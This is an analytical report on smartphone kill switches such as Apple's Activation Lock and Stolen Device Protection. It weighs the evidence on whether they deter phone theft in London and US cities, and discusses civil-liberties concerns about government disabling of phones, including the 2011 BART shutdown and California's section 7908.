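Apple's answer was Stolen Device Protection, available from iOS 17.3. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, the feature adds requirements at two levels, which Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* sets out:

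- Using saved passwords, erasing the phone or turning off Lost Mode takes Face ID or Touch ID. The passcode no longer works as a substitute.
- Changing the account password, the passcode or the enrolled faces and fingerprints takes a successful scan, a wait of an hour and then a second scan. So does signing out of the account or turning off Stolen Device Protection itself.

Nobody can turn off Find My while Stolen Device Protection is on. A thief with only the passcode would have to disable that protection first, and away from familiar places this requires two scans of the owner's face or fingerprint, an hour apart. The delay gives the owner time to notice the theft and mark the phone as lost.

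Apple at first left Stolen Device Protection off by default, so it didn't protect people who had never heard of it. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reported in February that the new version would turn it on for everyone. 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* later confirmed that iOS 26.4 had done so on personal phones, and that 26.4.1 extended the default to companies' devices. Apple's support page says only that the feature "might be turned on by default". This may be because the feature requires two-factor authentication, a passcode, Face ID or Touch ID, Find My and a setting that records significant locations.

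Since 2013, Activation Lock has required the owner's password to reactivate a phone, whether or not anyone has reported it lost. Stolen Device Protection guards the account settings that a thief would have to change to remove Activation Lock. The British press presented the change as a new kill switch. LBC used that phrase in *'You need to give up'*, its June 2026 report on remarks by Sir Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police. IBTimes UK wrote in *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* that a phone reported as lost could no longer be reactivated without its owner's password. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*, more accurately listed Activation Lock and Stolen Device Protection as successive measures.

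If many thieves were using stolen passcodes to remove the older lock, protecting the settings could make far more phones unsellable without any new lock, and London's police have reported a large fall in reactivations. This protection would do less against thieves who use other methods. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote in *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London* that police were going after middlemen who unlock phones or break them up for parts.

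By default, Stolen Device Protection does not apply its extra checks in familiar places, which can include anywhere the owner regularly uses the phone. The passcode works there as before, so a thief who steals a phone at the owner's usual café may still be able to exploit the old weakness. Users can close this gap by applying the extra checks everywhere, but they must then wait an hour to make routine changes at home. Even with the protection on, the passcode still works for Apple Pay purchases.

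The checks also constrain the owner. A victim can't change the protected settings on Apple's account website, and may have to wait before changing them on a new phone. An owner who wants to change a password quickly while travelling faces the same delay as a thief. Apple has in effect narrowed the owner's power to opt out, because otherwise anyone with the passcode could opt out too.

Android has a similar feature, Identity Check, which requires biometrics outside trusted places for actions such as resetting the phone, turning off Find Hub or removing a Google account. But a user can also turn Identity Check off with the Google account's password, plus a second factor if the account has two-step verification. This lets an owner whose fingerprint won't scan turn the feature off, but a thief who has obtained those credentials can do the same.

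### An honest buyer of a locked phone

Someone who buys a used iPhone can later find that it is locked to a stranger's account. If the phone was stolen, the lock is working as intended, although the honest buyer bears the loss instead of the thief. But the lock also blocks a legitimate new owner if the seller owned the phone and forgot to remove it from their account, which leaves the seller in control of it.

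Apple's advice makes the buyer responsible for checking a used phone. Its 2022 guide told buyers not to accept a phone until the seller had erased it and removed it from the seller's account. A phone that is ready for a new owner shows a "Hello" screen. If setup asks for the seller's password and the seller has left, the buyer must contact the seller and ask them to release the phone through a browser. This advice assumes the buyer has the phone in hand before paying.

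Buyers could once also check a phone on a public Apple web page, where anyone could enter its serial number or IMEI and learn whether Activation Lock was on. A seller who refused to give the number aroused suspicion. In January 2017 Apple removed the page without explanation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes Tool to Check if an iPhone or iPad is Activation* (2017). 9to5Mac objected that people buying online could no longer follow Apple's own advice, because they couldn't check a phone they couldn't see. The removal also made the lock less useful against theft, since a lock lowers the price of a stolen phone only if buyers can recognize it before they pay.

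The buyer of a locked phone can ask Apple to remove the lock, but needs proof of purchase. A receipt from a classified-ad seller may not persuade Apple, and arguably shouldn't, since a thief could write one. California's law doesn't help, because it doesn't cover second-hand sales. The buyer may legally own the phone, but it stays locked as long as Apple's records link it to the seller.

### An employer's phone

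California's law does not define "authorized user," but under Apple's instructions for administrators, the employer fills that role on a company phone. With an organization-linked lock, the company's device management service turns Activation Lock on or off by contacting Apple's servers directly, regardless of the phone's state and without any action by the employee.

A user-linked lock lets an employee lock a company phone with a personal Apple account. An employee who leaves could take the only password, so Apple disallows this lock by default on phones under company supervision. A company that wants to allow it must first collect a bypass code from the phone so that an administrator can clear the lock after the employee leaves. The code can become unretrievable 15 days after supervision begins.

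Administrators can also put a supervised iPhone into Managed Lost Mode, which locks the employee out. The management service can then get the phone's location even if location services are off. The employee can't end this mode. When an administrator ends it, the employee learns that the company collected the location.

On Android, an administrator can disable factory reset protection or name the account that unlocks a phone after a reset, according to BlackBerry's *Managing factory reset protection for Android Enterprise and Android Management devices*. One participant in the discussion under Google's post wrote that his company avoided the protection because others had forgotten to set up the accounts or had found that the accounts didn't unlock the phones. That is an anecdote, but it illustrates the risk that one mistake can lock a company out of all its phones.

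"Owner control" is an accurate term for a company phone, since the employer owns the device and can lock it, unlock it and opt out. The person who uses the phone every day has none of these powers unless the employer grants them. Remote disabling by someone other than the user is therefore already ordinary on work phones, where it rests on the employer's property rights and on an arrangement that the employee usually knows about.

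### A partner who controls the account

The hardest case for owner control is a household in which one person controls another's phone. An abusive partner may have set up the phone with their own account or may know the victim's password, and Apple's servers would then treat that partner as the owner. The partner could track the phone on a map, mark it as lost or erase it. After an erasure, the victim might not have the credentials needed to set up the phone again. It is unclear how often this happens, but each step uses the feature as Apple designed it.

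A partner without the password can do less. Apple's Lost Mode page says that someone marking a family member's iPhone as lost must enter that person's account password if the phone has no passcode. This implies that a relative in the same Family Sharing group can lock a phone that has a passcode without knowing the account password. The victim could then unlock it with the passcode, so the lock would only interrupt their use of the phone. On Android, a partner would know the phone number that Remote Lock asks for and could probably guess the answer to a security question, but the victim could undo this lock too by unlocking the screen as usual.

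By default, Stolen Device Protection does little here because it relaxes its extra checks at home, where a partner who knows the passcode is most likely to use it. Apple's guide to personal safety describes a stricter setting that the user can choose. That setting helps only a victim whose own account is on the phone. If the account belongs to the partner, stronger account protection strengthens the partner's control of the device, and the victim's best remedy may be a different phone.

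## Whether locking stolen phones deters theft

Locking a stolen phone doesn't bring it back to its owner. California required a lock on new phones because its legislators expected thieves to steal fewer of them, and that expectation depends on four premises:

- Thieves steal phones mainly to resell them.
- A locked phone sells for much less than a working one.
- Thieves know this when they choose what to steal.
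- Thieves who give up on locked phones don't steal something else instead.

### Resale, price and what thieves know

Farrell describes interviews with phone thieves, who judged by sight whether a phone was worth stealing and preferred expensive, fashionable models that would be easy to sell. More recent evidence from London also suggests that resale motivates theft. According to The National's *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'*, police there have seen adverts on Snapchat offering children up to £380 to steal one iPhone, with a £100 bonus for stealing ten. Whoever placed the adverts presumably expected to sell the phones for more than they offered the children.

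Some thieves don't choose the phone they steal. About 16 percent of phone thefts in London in 2015 were thefts from bags, according to police figures in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016). The team assumed that nobody steals a bag for the particular phone inside it. Phone locks can still make bags less worth stealing on average, but the deterrent is weaker than for phones snatched from someone's hand.

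There is less evidence on what a locked phone sells for. The Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) cites London police intelligence indicating that Apple's 2013 software had lowered the black-market value of some iPhones, but gives no prices. The Canadian recycling firm in Farrell's study paid for Apple devices only if the seller had removed the iCloud account and turned off Find My iPhone, so it paid nothing for locked iPhones. But sellers have auctioned locked phones on eBay to people who wanted the parts or thought they could defeat the lock, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*.

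Thieves can't see whether a phone's lock is on. Gascón, the San Francisco prosecutor, suggested that results were disappointing in some cities because older iPhones weren't locked by default, so thieves still took a chance. Many owners didn't protect their phones without prompting. In the 2014/15 Crime Survey for England and Wales, just over half of phone owners said they used a PIN or lock code, and 21 percent had installed an app to lock the phone remotely. Thieves therefore had to learn from experience, or from their buyers, how many iPhones had become hard to resell.

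### Three cities after September 2013

Secure Our Smartphones, the prosecutors' coalition, compared thefts before and after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It published a first report in June 2014 and an update in February 2015. The table combines figures from both reports, as given by MacRumors (2015) and The Register (2015).

| | iPhone thefts, first report | iPhone thefts, update | All smartphone thefts, update |
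|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −19% | −25% | −16% |
| San Francisco | −38% | −40% | −27% |
| London | −24% | −50% | −40% |

A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the lock's effect from that of other changes in the same period. The two outlets also reported different periods. MacRumors described the update as covering the 12 months after Activation Lock's launch, but The Register dated the New York and San Francisco figures from January 2013 to December 2014. If The Register was right, part of the American decline may have happened before the lock was introduced.

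The coalition also reported on cities whose officials were campaigning for a mandatory lock. Police data that the Wall Street Journal collected from other cities were much less favourable. According to 9to5Mac's summary, iPhone thefts fell by 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin, but rose by 32 percent in Seattle. Commsrisk, a trade site on telecoms risk, said the same article showed contradictory patterns. The lock works the same way everywhere, so local conditions must explain much of the difference between a rise in one city and a 40 percent fall in another.

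The 50 percent fall in London iPhone thefts is the hardest figure to accept. The Behavioural Insights Team, using Metropolitan Police records, put iPhone thefts at more than 1,000 a week in 2014 and 800 a week in 2015, a fall of 20 percent. Both figures can be right only if they count different offences, or if iPhone thefts halved by late 2014 and then rebounded. The coalition's own London figures also imply that something besides Apple's lock reduced thefts. If iPhones made up 56 percent of stolen phones, as in the police data to January 2014, and iPhone thefts halved, then thefts of other phones must have fallen by about a quarter for the total to fall by 40 percent.

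### What the London comparison assumes

The coalition's first report also gave a London figure for Samsung phones, which allows a better test than the iPhone figure alone. In the months after Activation Lock appeared, iPhone thefts fell by 24 percent while Samsung thefts rose by 3 percent, according to a 2026 IBTimes UK article.

A difference-in-differences comparison uses the change in Samsung thefts to estimate how iPhone thefts would have changed without the lock. Subtracting Samsung's change of 3 percent from the iPhone's change of −24 percent gives an effect of −27 percentage points. Anything that affected both brands equally cancels out. London's police had started a campaign against phone theft, Operation Ringtone, in February 2013. ITPro's *Metropolitan Police launches campaign to tackle rising iPhone theft* reports that police said the campaign had cut phone thefts by almost 10 percent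 in the first five boroughs. They then extended it to all 32. A before-and-after comparison of iPhone thefts alone could mistakenly attribute that reduction to Apple's lock.

The subtraction gives the effect of the lock only if iPhone and Samsung thefts would have changed by the same percentage without it. That is doubtful for late 2013. Apple released two new iPhones alongside the lock, and thefts tend to rise when a new handset comes out. If more Londoners were buying Samsungs that winter, Samsung thefts would have risen for that reason alone. Samsung had also added its own Reactivation Lock to a few models in 2013, so some phones in the comparison group had a similar lock.

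The method also assumes that Apple's lock had no effect on Samsung thefts. If thieves switched from iPhones to Samsungs, the comparison counts each of those thefts twice, once as a drop in iPhone thefts and once as a rise in Samsung thefts.

The lock's estimated effect depends on how thefts would have changed without it. Suppose thieves took 1,000 iPhones and 300 Samsungs a week before the lock, and 760 iPhones and 309 Samsungs afterwards. If thefts would otherwise have stayed the same, the lock stopped 240 iPhone thefts a week, and at most 9 of those moved to Samsungs. If thefts of both brands would have fallen by 10 percent anyway, to 900 and 270, the lock stopped only 140 iPhone thefts a week, and as many as 39 of those could have moved to Samsungs. The net reduction would then be 101 thefts a week, or about 9 percent of the 1,170 expected. The published percentages are compatible with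 either case.

The Home Office's 2014 paper used daily police records from August 2012 to 5 January 2014 and allowed for the existing trend in thefts. iPhone thefts rose when the new models came out, then fell faster than they had before. By the end of the period, London had between 3 and 15 fewer iPhone thefts a day than expected from the earlier trend, a statistically significant difference at the 95 percent level. Thieves were taking about 150 iPhones a day in London, so the lock reduced thefts by between 2 and 10 percent.

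This estimate is far below the coalition's 24 percent. The data end less than four months after the lock's release, and the Home Office may have been right to expect a larger effect once the change became widely known. Still, this estimate deserves more weight than the coalition's because it doesn't attribute to the lock a decline that was already under way.

### Whether thieves switched to other phones

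In San Francisco, iPhone thefts fell by 38 percent and Samsung thefts rose by 12 percent. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) argues in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* that thieves in the city had been stealing so many more iPhones than Samsungs that these changes barely narrowed the gap. He was responding to some people who took the percentages as a sign that thieves now preferred Samsungs.

The London records don't show a large switch to Samsung phones either. Thieves took an average of 318 a week in 2013 and 304 in 2015. But the records are also some evidence against the view that Apple's lock drove the overall decline. Londoners reported almost 100,000 stolen phones in 2013 and just over 70,000 in 2015, a fall of about 30 percent, while Apple's share of the total rose from 56 to 58.8 percent. Thefts of iPhones, which had the strongest lock, fell slightly more slowly than phone thefts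 overall. One reason may be that BlackBerry thefts were declining. The Behavioural Insights Team had no market-share data for 2015, so it could not calculate each brand's risk directly.

It instead used an index called the Mobile Phone Theft Ratio, which Farrell and a colleague, Jennifer Mailley, had developed in 2007. The ratio divides a model's share of thefts in which the thief could have chosen the phone, such as snatches, by its share of thefts in which the thief probably didn't, such as burglaries. A model that made up 20 percent of snatched phones and 10 percent of phones taken in burglaries would have a ratio of 2. The burglary figure stands in for how common the model is, on the assumption that burglars and street thieves encounter roughly the same mix of phones.

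The Behavioural Insights Team and the Home Office wanted to inform buyers as well as measure the risk of theft. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (2014), people rarely think about security unless prompted, and better-informed customers would push manufacturers to make phones less attractive to thieves, as had happened with cars.

In the data to January 2014, four of the five most targeted models were iPhones, with the iPhone 5 well ahead. In 2015 the HTC M8 came first and the Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge second. The HTC's position means little, because it rests on only 328 thefts. Samsung's rise is consistent with Apple's lock having pushed some thieves towards expensive Android phones, but thieves also like new flagship models regardless of locks. By brand, Apple was still the most targeted in 2015, two years after it introduced the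 lock.

These figures don't count thieves who switched to stealing laptops or wallets. Farrell thought such displacement was unlikely to cancel the benefit, citing a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers which found that most good crime-prevention schemes cause little displacement and that many also reduce crime nearby. His main example is car theft, which fell by around three-quarters in many rich countries as vehicle security improved. Cars are an imperfect comparison, though, because an immobilizer stops a thief from driving the car away, while a phone lock doesn't make the phone harder to snatch and only limits what the thief can do with it afterwards.

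### National estimates

Phone theft also fell in national surveys, from 3.1 million American victims in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). The magazine warned that slight differences in method between its two surveys could account for some of the drop. The figures also don't separate thefts by type of phone, as CIO's *Smartphone 'kill switch' effectively thwarts thieves* pointed out, so they can't show whether iPhone thefts fell faster than thefts of other phones.

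The reported fall could also be due to chance. For the 2013 estimate, Consumer Reports (2014) surveyed 3,110 adults online and gave a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points for smartphone owners, which implies that about 1,700 respondents owned one. If 2 percent of those owners had a phone stolen, the estimate of 3.1 million is based on about 34 people. Random variation alone could then move the estimate by about a third in either direction, which is as large as the reported fall.

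According to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a face-to-face survey with more than 30,000 respondents, the number of phone-theft victims fell from 742,000 in 2012/13 to 538,000 in 2014/15. The share of phone owners who were victims fell from 1.7 to 1.2 percent between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 surveys, the largest drop in the decade covered. Robberies made up 10 percent of phone-theft incidents in 2012/13 and 5 percent in 2014/15.

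The Behavioural Insights Team judged it likely, though not certain, that manufacturers' security features played a significant part in the decline in phone thefts, and the timing is consistent with that. But phone thefts fell for every type of offence in the survey, including those in which the thief rarely chooses the phone. Crime in general was also falling in England and Wales, so some of the decline would probably have happened without any lock.

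### What the 2015 laws added

Almost all this evidence concerns thefts before 1 July 2015, when the Minnesota and California requirements began to apply, so it is about Apple's lock, and to a lesser extent Samsung's, rather than a legal mandate. England had no kill-switch law, yet its largest recorded fall in phone theft came in this period. Apple also began turning Activation Lock on by default in autumn 2014, before any law required phones even to prompt users to turn on a lock.

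Gascón nevertheless credited California's law with a larger success. In 2017 he said that robberies involving smartphones in San Francisco had fallen 50 percent from their 2013 peak, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?*. Measuring from that peak exaggerates the law's effect. Crime tends to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, and smartphone thefts in the city had already fallen 27 percent by December 2014, according to the coalition's own update. If the two series are comparable, more than half of the decline came before the law applied.

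The laws could have had some effect before their start date. Elmer-DeWitt passed on a reader's observation that Google and Microsoft promised their kill switches only after Minnesota passed its law. Companies that expected a mandate in California had a reason to build the lock early. A comparison of thefts before and after July 2015 would miss any thefts that these early locks prevented.

Isolating the laws' effect would require comparing thefts of Android phones in states with and without a mandate. That would be difficult, because manufacturers had little reason to make a separate phone for California, and customers elsewhere got the same lock. Farrell's peer-reviewed article doesn't provide this comparison, since he reviewed earlier research and finished writing before the requirements took effect. The case that the mandates themselves reduced theft therefore rests mostly on the plausible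 claim that they sped up the spread of locks to Android phones.

### Why theft remained common in London

Activation Lock had existed for years when phone theft again became a major problem in London. Hindustan Times' *Apple's 'kill switch' turns stolen phones useless* reports that thieves stole 587,498 phones there between 2017 and February 2024, and that police recovered 13,998, or 2.4 percent. The average was about 82,000 thefts a year, more than in 2015 but fewer than in 2013. That average includes the pandemic lockdowns, when far fewer people carried phones through central London, so thefts in the other years were probably higher. By early 2025, the officer leading the police response was describing thefts "on an industrial scale," according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes one thousand stolen phones in a week*.

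By then, police had given Apple the details of 4,177 iPhones stolen in one year to learn what happened to them. The Metropolitan Police published the results in *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*. Activation Lock had been on in 70 percent of the phones, and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network. Of the phones that reconnected, 80 percent did so abroad, most often in Algeria and then in China.

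These percentages imply that at least 54 percent of the sample were locked phones that reconnected, even if every unlocked phone reconnected as well. That is more than three-quarters of the locked phones. Connecting to Apple's network doesn't necessarily mean that a phone is back in normal use or that its lock failed, because a failed attempt to set up a phone also contacts Apple's servers. The police said they were still working with Apple to understand the data.

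Some stolen phones returned to use despite the lock, because thieves knew the passcode or grabbed the phone while its screen was unlocked, which made the lock easier to turn off. iDrop News' *London Smartphone Theft Continues to Spiral Out of Control* gives this as a reason snatching is popular, so the growth of street snatches may be partly a response to the lock.

Exporting stolen phones got around the carriers' blocklists and also raised the price of phones that thieves had managed to unlock. The National reported that a phone from London is worth more in China than a local one because it lacks the restrictions that the Chinese government imposes. Locked phones could still supply screens, cameras and other parts. Nobody has published how many exported phones buyers used whole and how many they took apart.

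The trade was large, though its value is uncertain. In April 2026 three men pleaded guilty to handling stolen goods for a network that police say sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40 percent of those stolen in London at the time. Hindustan Times, relaying a Daily Mail investigation, described a £180 million gang that had moved about 62,000 phones. That is about £2,900 a phone, an implausible resale price. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has put the whole trade at £50 million a year, which is a much more plausible £640 or so a phone at recent levels of theft.

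### The 2026 police figures

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police and Apple announced that they would share data on stolen phones. The police supply identifiers of phones reported stolen, and Apple's records show whether those phones reappear. The data should also help police learn where exported phones go and whether dealers break them up for parts. Apple had already begun turning on Stolen Device Protection by default. This feature makes it harder for a thief who has the passcode to remove Activation Lock.

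News reports differed on the results. IBTimes UK wrote that reactivations had fallen by around 60 percent. It also reported that about 80 percent of stolen devices had previously been reactivated abroad, and that Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the force, had told LBC radio the figure was now 20 percent or less. Both accounts probably describe the same change, since a fall from 80 to 20 percent is 60 percentage points. But that fall means three-quarters of the reactivations have stopped, rather than 60 percent.

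The Metropolitan Police's written announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, is more cautious and gives no percentage. It describes early data in which "a significant number" of stolen phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but doesn't give the size of the sample or how long the police and Apple followed the phones.

Much of the apparent improvement could come from the shorter follow-up time. TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* quotes Rowley saying "the vast majority of phones" stolen in recent weeks had not been factory reset. But a phone stolen three weeks ago may still be in a shipping container and could be reset next month, whereas the earlier sample gave phones longer to turn up. The 80 percent starting point is also uncertain if it comes from that sample, which counted connections to Apple's network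 rather than successful reactivations. Rowley's figures may prove right, but a fair test would follow two groups of phones for the same number of months and count only those that a new user could set up.

Phone thefts have clearly fallen. Police recorded 14,000 fewer thefts from the person and robberies involving phones in the year to May 2026, down 18 percent. The first five months of 2026 had 6,700 fewer than the same months of 2025, down 20.6 percent, so the other 7,300 of the drop came between June and December 2025, before Apple changed its default. Thefts fell about 16 percent in those earlier months, so the decline sped up only a little in 2026.

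The fall was also concentrated in Westminster, which accounted for two-thirds of London's reduction. The borough had 4,500 fewer phone thefts in the first five months of 2026, a drop of 45.8 percent, while thefts in the rest of London fell about 10 percent. Apple's change applied to iPhones in every borough, whereas the police had concentrated on the West End, which is in Westminster. Apple's change could still explain some of the difference, because thieves who supply exporters may have worked more in Westminster than elsewhere, and a better lock would affect them most. Even so, policing looks like the larger cause so far.

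The Metropolitan Police credits its own crackdown for the fall in phone theft. *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown* describes how officers used remotely launched drones and fast electric motorcycles to catch thieves on e-bikes. A four-week operation early in 2026 led to 248 arrests. Vehicle crime in London also fell by 13.9 percent in the financial year 2025/26, which phone locks can't explain.

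### What reactivation is worth to a thief

A simple calculation shows what a fall in reactivation from 80 to 20 percent would do to the incentive to steal, if Rowley's figures hold up. Suppose a working phone sells for £300 and a locked one for £60 in parts. These prices are only illustrative. The expected value of a stolen phone is the chance of reactivation times £300, plus the chance that it stays locked times £60:

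- At 80 percent reactivation: 0.8 × £300 + 0.2 × £60 = £252.
- At 20 percent reactivation: 0.2 × £300 + 0.8 × £60 = £108.

The value falls by 57 percent. Each 10-point cut in the reactivation rate lowers it by another £24, but never below the £60 that the parts fetch. If the parts were worth £150, the same improvement in the lock would lower the value by only a third, from £270 to £180. Measures against the trade in parts could therefore matter as much as a stronger lock.

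A 57 percent fall in a stolen phone's value, from £252 to £108, could reduce thefts by more or less than 57 percent. The effect depends on how many thieves would take the risk for £252 but not for £108, which nobody has measured. Some might even steal more, since a thief who needs a certain income would have to take more than twice as many phones to earn it. The risk of arrest would rise with each theft, which would limit any increase.

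The same arithmetic applies to thieves switching brands. Suppose a stolen Android phone is worth £126 on average and a stolen iPhone £252. A thief with a choice takes the iPhone. If the iPhone's value drops to £108, the Android phone becomes the better target. IBTimes UK raised this concern about Android owners in 2026, and the Metropolitan Police wants every phone company to publish data on stolen devices and reconnections. Those data would show whether thieves are switching. London's theft totals can't show this because they don't separate the brands.

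## Disabling by the state or by attackers

A lock that makes a stolen phone useless can do the same to the owner's phone if someone else gives the command. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organization in San Francisco, opposed California's bill mainly for this reason. EFF's *SB 962 (Leno)* (2014), a letter to the chair of an Assembly committee dated 16 June, accepts that anti-theft tools can help but objects to the state requiring one. Its case against the switch, together with a blog post from the same week, comes down to three claims:

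- The bill didn't specify who could activate the switch.
- Once every phone had the mechanism, other people could exploit it, including the police and criminals.
- The legal limits on government use could change, while the mechanism would stay in the phones.

The letter also argued that a mandate could "lock in" a poor solution and discourage the dozens of companies that sold anti-theft apps. This point was weaker because the law allowed other companies to keep offering their own tools. An ordinary app also can't easily survive a factory reset, so the company that controls the operating system had to build the part that survives a reset anyway.

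EFF's concern about the police came from an event in its own city three years earlier.

### The BART shutdown

On 3 July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the regional rail system, shot and killed Charles Hill at San Francisco's Civic Center station. Protesters gathered there eight days later. One climbed onto a train and others held doors open, and the protest disrupted 96 trains, about two-thirds of those running in the rush hour, according to a letter BART later sent its customers. BART's police then learned of another protest planned for 11 August. The organizers intended to give people instructions by phone once they were on the platforms, and to have them text the positions of police.

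At 4 p.m. that day, when the protesters were due to assemble, BART cut mobile service on platforms in downtown San Francisco. Some concourses lost service too, though phones still worked at street level. BART controlled the wireless network in its stations and told the carriers about the shutdown only shortly before it began. It restored service at 7 p.m., an hour earlier than planned.

BART defended the shutdown as a safety measure, because people on a crowded platform can fall onto the electrified track. It also argued that it had never opened its platforms to protest. Passengers still had courtesy phones and train intercoms, and more than 120 extra officers and staff were on duty. BART received no reports of passenger emergencies, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because passengers couldn't use their cell phones to report them. BART expressed regret that the shutdown also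 cut off passengers who had nothing to do with the protest.

Ozer wrote in *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that BART was the first known government agency in the United States to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest. BART left the network on when protesters returned on 15 August. Civil liberties groups then backed away from their threats to sue, Elias (2011) reported for the Associated Press in *SF protests go on without new wireless shutdowns*. But in December BART adopted a policy allowing it to turn off the network again under certain conditions, according to Government Technology.

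### What section 7908 required

State senator Alex Padilla responded with a bill to require a court order for such shutdowns, as California had long done for traditional telephone service. Governor Brown vetoed it in 2012 because he wanted police to be able to interrupt service to protect the public, according to the Benton Institute's *California Bill to Restrict Wireless Communication Shutdowns Clears First Hurdle*. Brown signed Padilla's second bill in 2013, and it became section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code.

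Section 7908, in the text that Public.Law reproduces, prohibited state and local agencies from interrupting communications service for public safety, or to prevent illegal use, without an order from a judge or similar officer. The order had to include three findings:

- There was probable cause to believe that someone was using the service unlawfully or would do so.
- Without immediate action, there would be serious, direct and immediate danger to public safety, health or welfare.
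- The interruption was narrowly tailored to protect free speech and other legal rights.

The order also had to identify the customer or area affected, and the interruption had to end once the danger had passed.

An agency could act without an order only in an "extreme emergency" that involved immediate danger of death or great bodily injury and left too little time to reach a judge. It still needed grounds for an order. The agency then had six hours to apply to a court, or at most 24 if it explained the delay under penalty of perjury. It had to give the service provider a signed statement describing the emergency and, in most cases, post a notice on its website.

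BART's shutdown would probably not have qualified as an emergency under these rules. BART had its most detailed information about the protest on 10 August, a day beforehand, so it had time to ask a judge. The judge might well have refused, because cutting off every passenger on a platform is hard to describe as narrowly tailored.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that police could use the emergency exception to shut down phones at a protest. Its article, which Common Dreams (2014) republished, described the exception as needing "no independent approval". The agency needed no approval in advance, but it had to apply to a court afterwards. A later hearing doesn't help people whose phones stop working during a protest, and BART's three-hour shutdown would have ended before the application was due. Section 7908 also set no penalty for an agency that wrongly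 declared an emergency.

SB 962 extended these rules to phone locks. Under Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), any government request to "interrupt communications service" by means of the required lock is subject to section 7908. This provision matters because section 7908 was written with carriers in mind, and a request to lock a phone would probably go to Apple or Google instead. The provision doesn't require either company to build a way for police to send commands.

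The protection had gaps. The Center for Democracy and Technology specifically feared that police would use kill switches to stop people from recording, and police could argue that locking a phone didn't interrupt a communications service. Section 7908's definition of a government entity covered state and local bodies but not federal ones. The section also had no force outside California, although manufacturers would sell the same phones across the country, as Jonathan Peters pointed out in the Columbia Journalism Review (*Why California's smartphone 'kill switch' law should concern journalists*, 2014).

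### Who could give the command

EFF correctly pointed out that the bill did not specify who could trigger the lock, and neither did the final law. According to a San Francisco Examiner report cited in CJR, EFF lobbied unsuccessfully for an amendment that would have let only the phone's owner trigger it. The federal bill of the same year named the account holder, so suitable wording was available.

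Other parts of California's law make the omission less dangerous. The lock only has to work while the phone is away from its authorized user, who must be able to reverse it. Protesters normally have their phones with them, so if police had such a lock triggered, the protesters could unlock their phones with their passcodes. Apple's Lost Mode can be turned off this way.

These are only minimum requirements, however, so the law doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building a stronger lock that also shuts out the owner. An owner-only clause would have settled the matter. EFF's criticism of the drafting is therefore valid, but EFF overstates the bill when it says it mandates "the technical ability to disable every phone sold in California."

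### What the mandate added

EFF wrote in its letter that a switch in every phone by default would not exist "but for" the bill. This was mostly wrong for iPhones, because Apple released Activation Lock before Leno introduced the bill and made it the default before the law applied. In the same letter, EFF also cited Apple's Find My iPhone and more than 30 other tools as evidence that a mandate was unnecessary.

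The more common such tools already were, the less new danger a mandate could add, so EFF's two points are in tension. They are consistent only if the danger comes from having one standard lock in nearly every phone. A government could then reach almost every phone by pressuring just Apple and Google, whereas it would struggle to reach owners through any single company if they had installed apps from 30 different ones. That worry is reasonable, but Apple had created its part of the problem voluntarily. The mandate added to the problem mainly on Android phones, where the industry had also already promised locks.

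In a more technical reply to EFF, an anonymous commenter in the Boing Boing forum discussion *California's cell-phone kill switch is a solution that's worse than the problem* argued that a court order to Verizon can't lock an iPhone because Verizon doesn't have its customers' Apple passwords. The commenter is right about Verizon but overlooks Apple, which runs the activation servers and can refuse a phone a certificate without the owner's password.

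Even with Apple's help, locking phones would be a clumsy way for police to silence a crowd. They would first have to identify the phones present. Refusing a certificate wouldn't affect a phone already in use, and most owners could undo a screen lock within seconds. BART avoided these problems in 2011, before Apple had released Activation Lock, by switching off the network for everyone on the platform without knowing who they were.

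A lock aimed at one known person is more practical. It could disable the phone of someone who is abroad or whom police can't find, at least if that person has to erase the phone and set it up again. Police who can find the person can usually take the phone, and investigators generally want a suspect's phone unlocked so they can read it.

Users can opt out, but EFF noted that few people change default settings, and Peters doubted that opting out would stop a determined agency. His doubt has some basis on an iPhone, because turning off Find My unlinks the phone from the owner's account but leaves the owner dependent on Apple for activation and software updates. Opting out therefore protects owners better against someone who has stolen their password than against a government with Apple's cooperation.

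The bill analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists both BART and its police department as supporters of SB 962. Phone theft on trains gave BART an ordinary reason to support the bill, though its history may make that support look suspicious. Many other police organizations and San Francisco's municipal transport agency also supported the bill.

### How the legal limits changed

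Section 7908 was due to expire at the end of the decade, according to EFF's blog post, but the legislature replaced it early. The 2013 act had directed the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends legal reforms, to study the subject and propose improvements, according to Our Weekly (2016). In September 2017, Governor Brown signed the resulting law, which repealed section 7908 and put new rules in the Penal Code.

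Most of the changes in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) strengthened the limits on government shutoffs. The head of the agency, or a deputy, must now apply for the order under oath. The judge must also find that people would still have "ample alternative means of communication". A customer whose service the government has cut can ask a court to restore it, and FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* lists that right as current in January 2026. The agency must notify an affected customer whose identity it knows, but not when it cuts off everyone in an area, so passengers in a repeat of the BART shutdown would get no individual notice.

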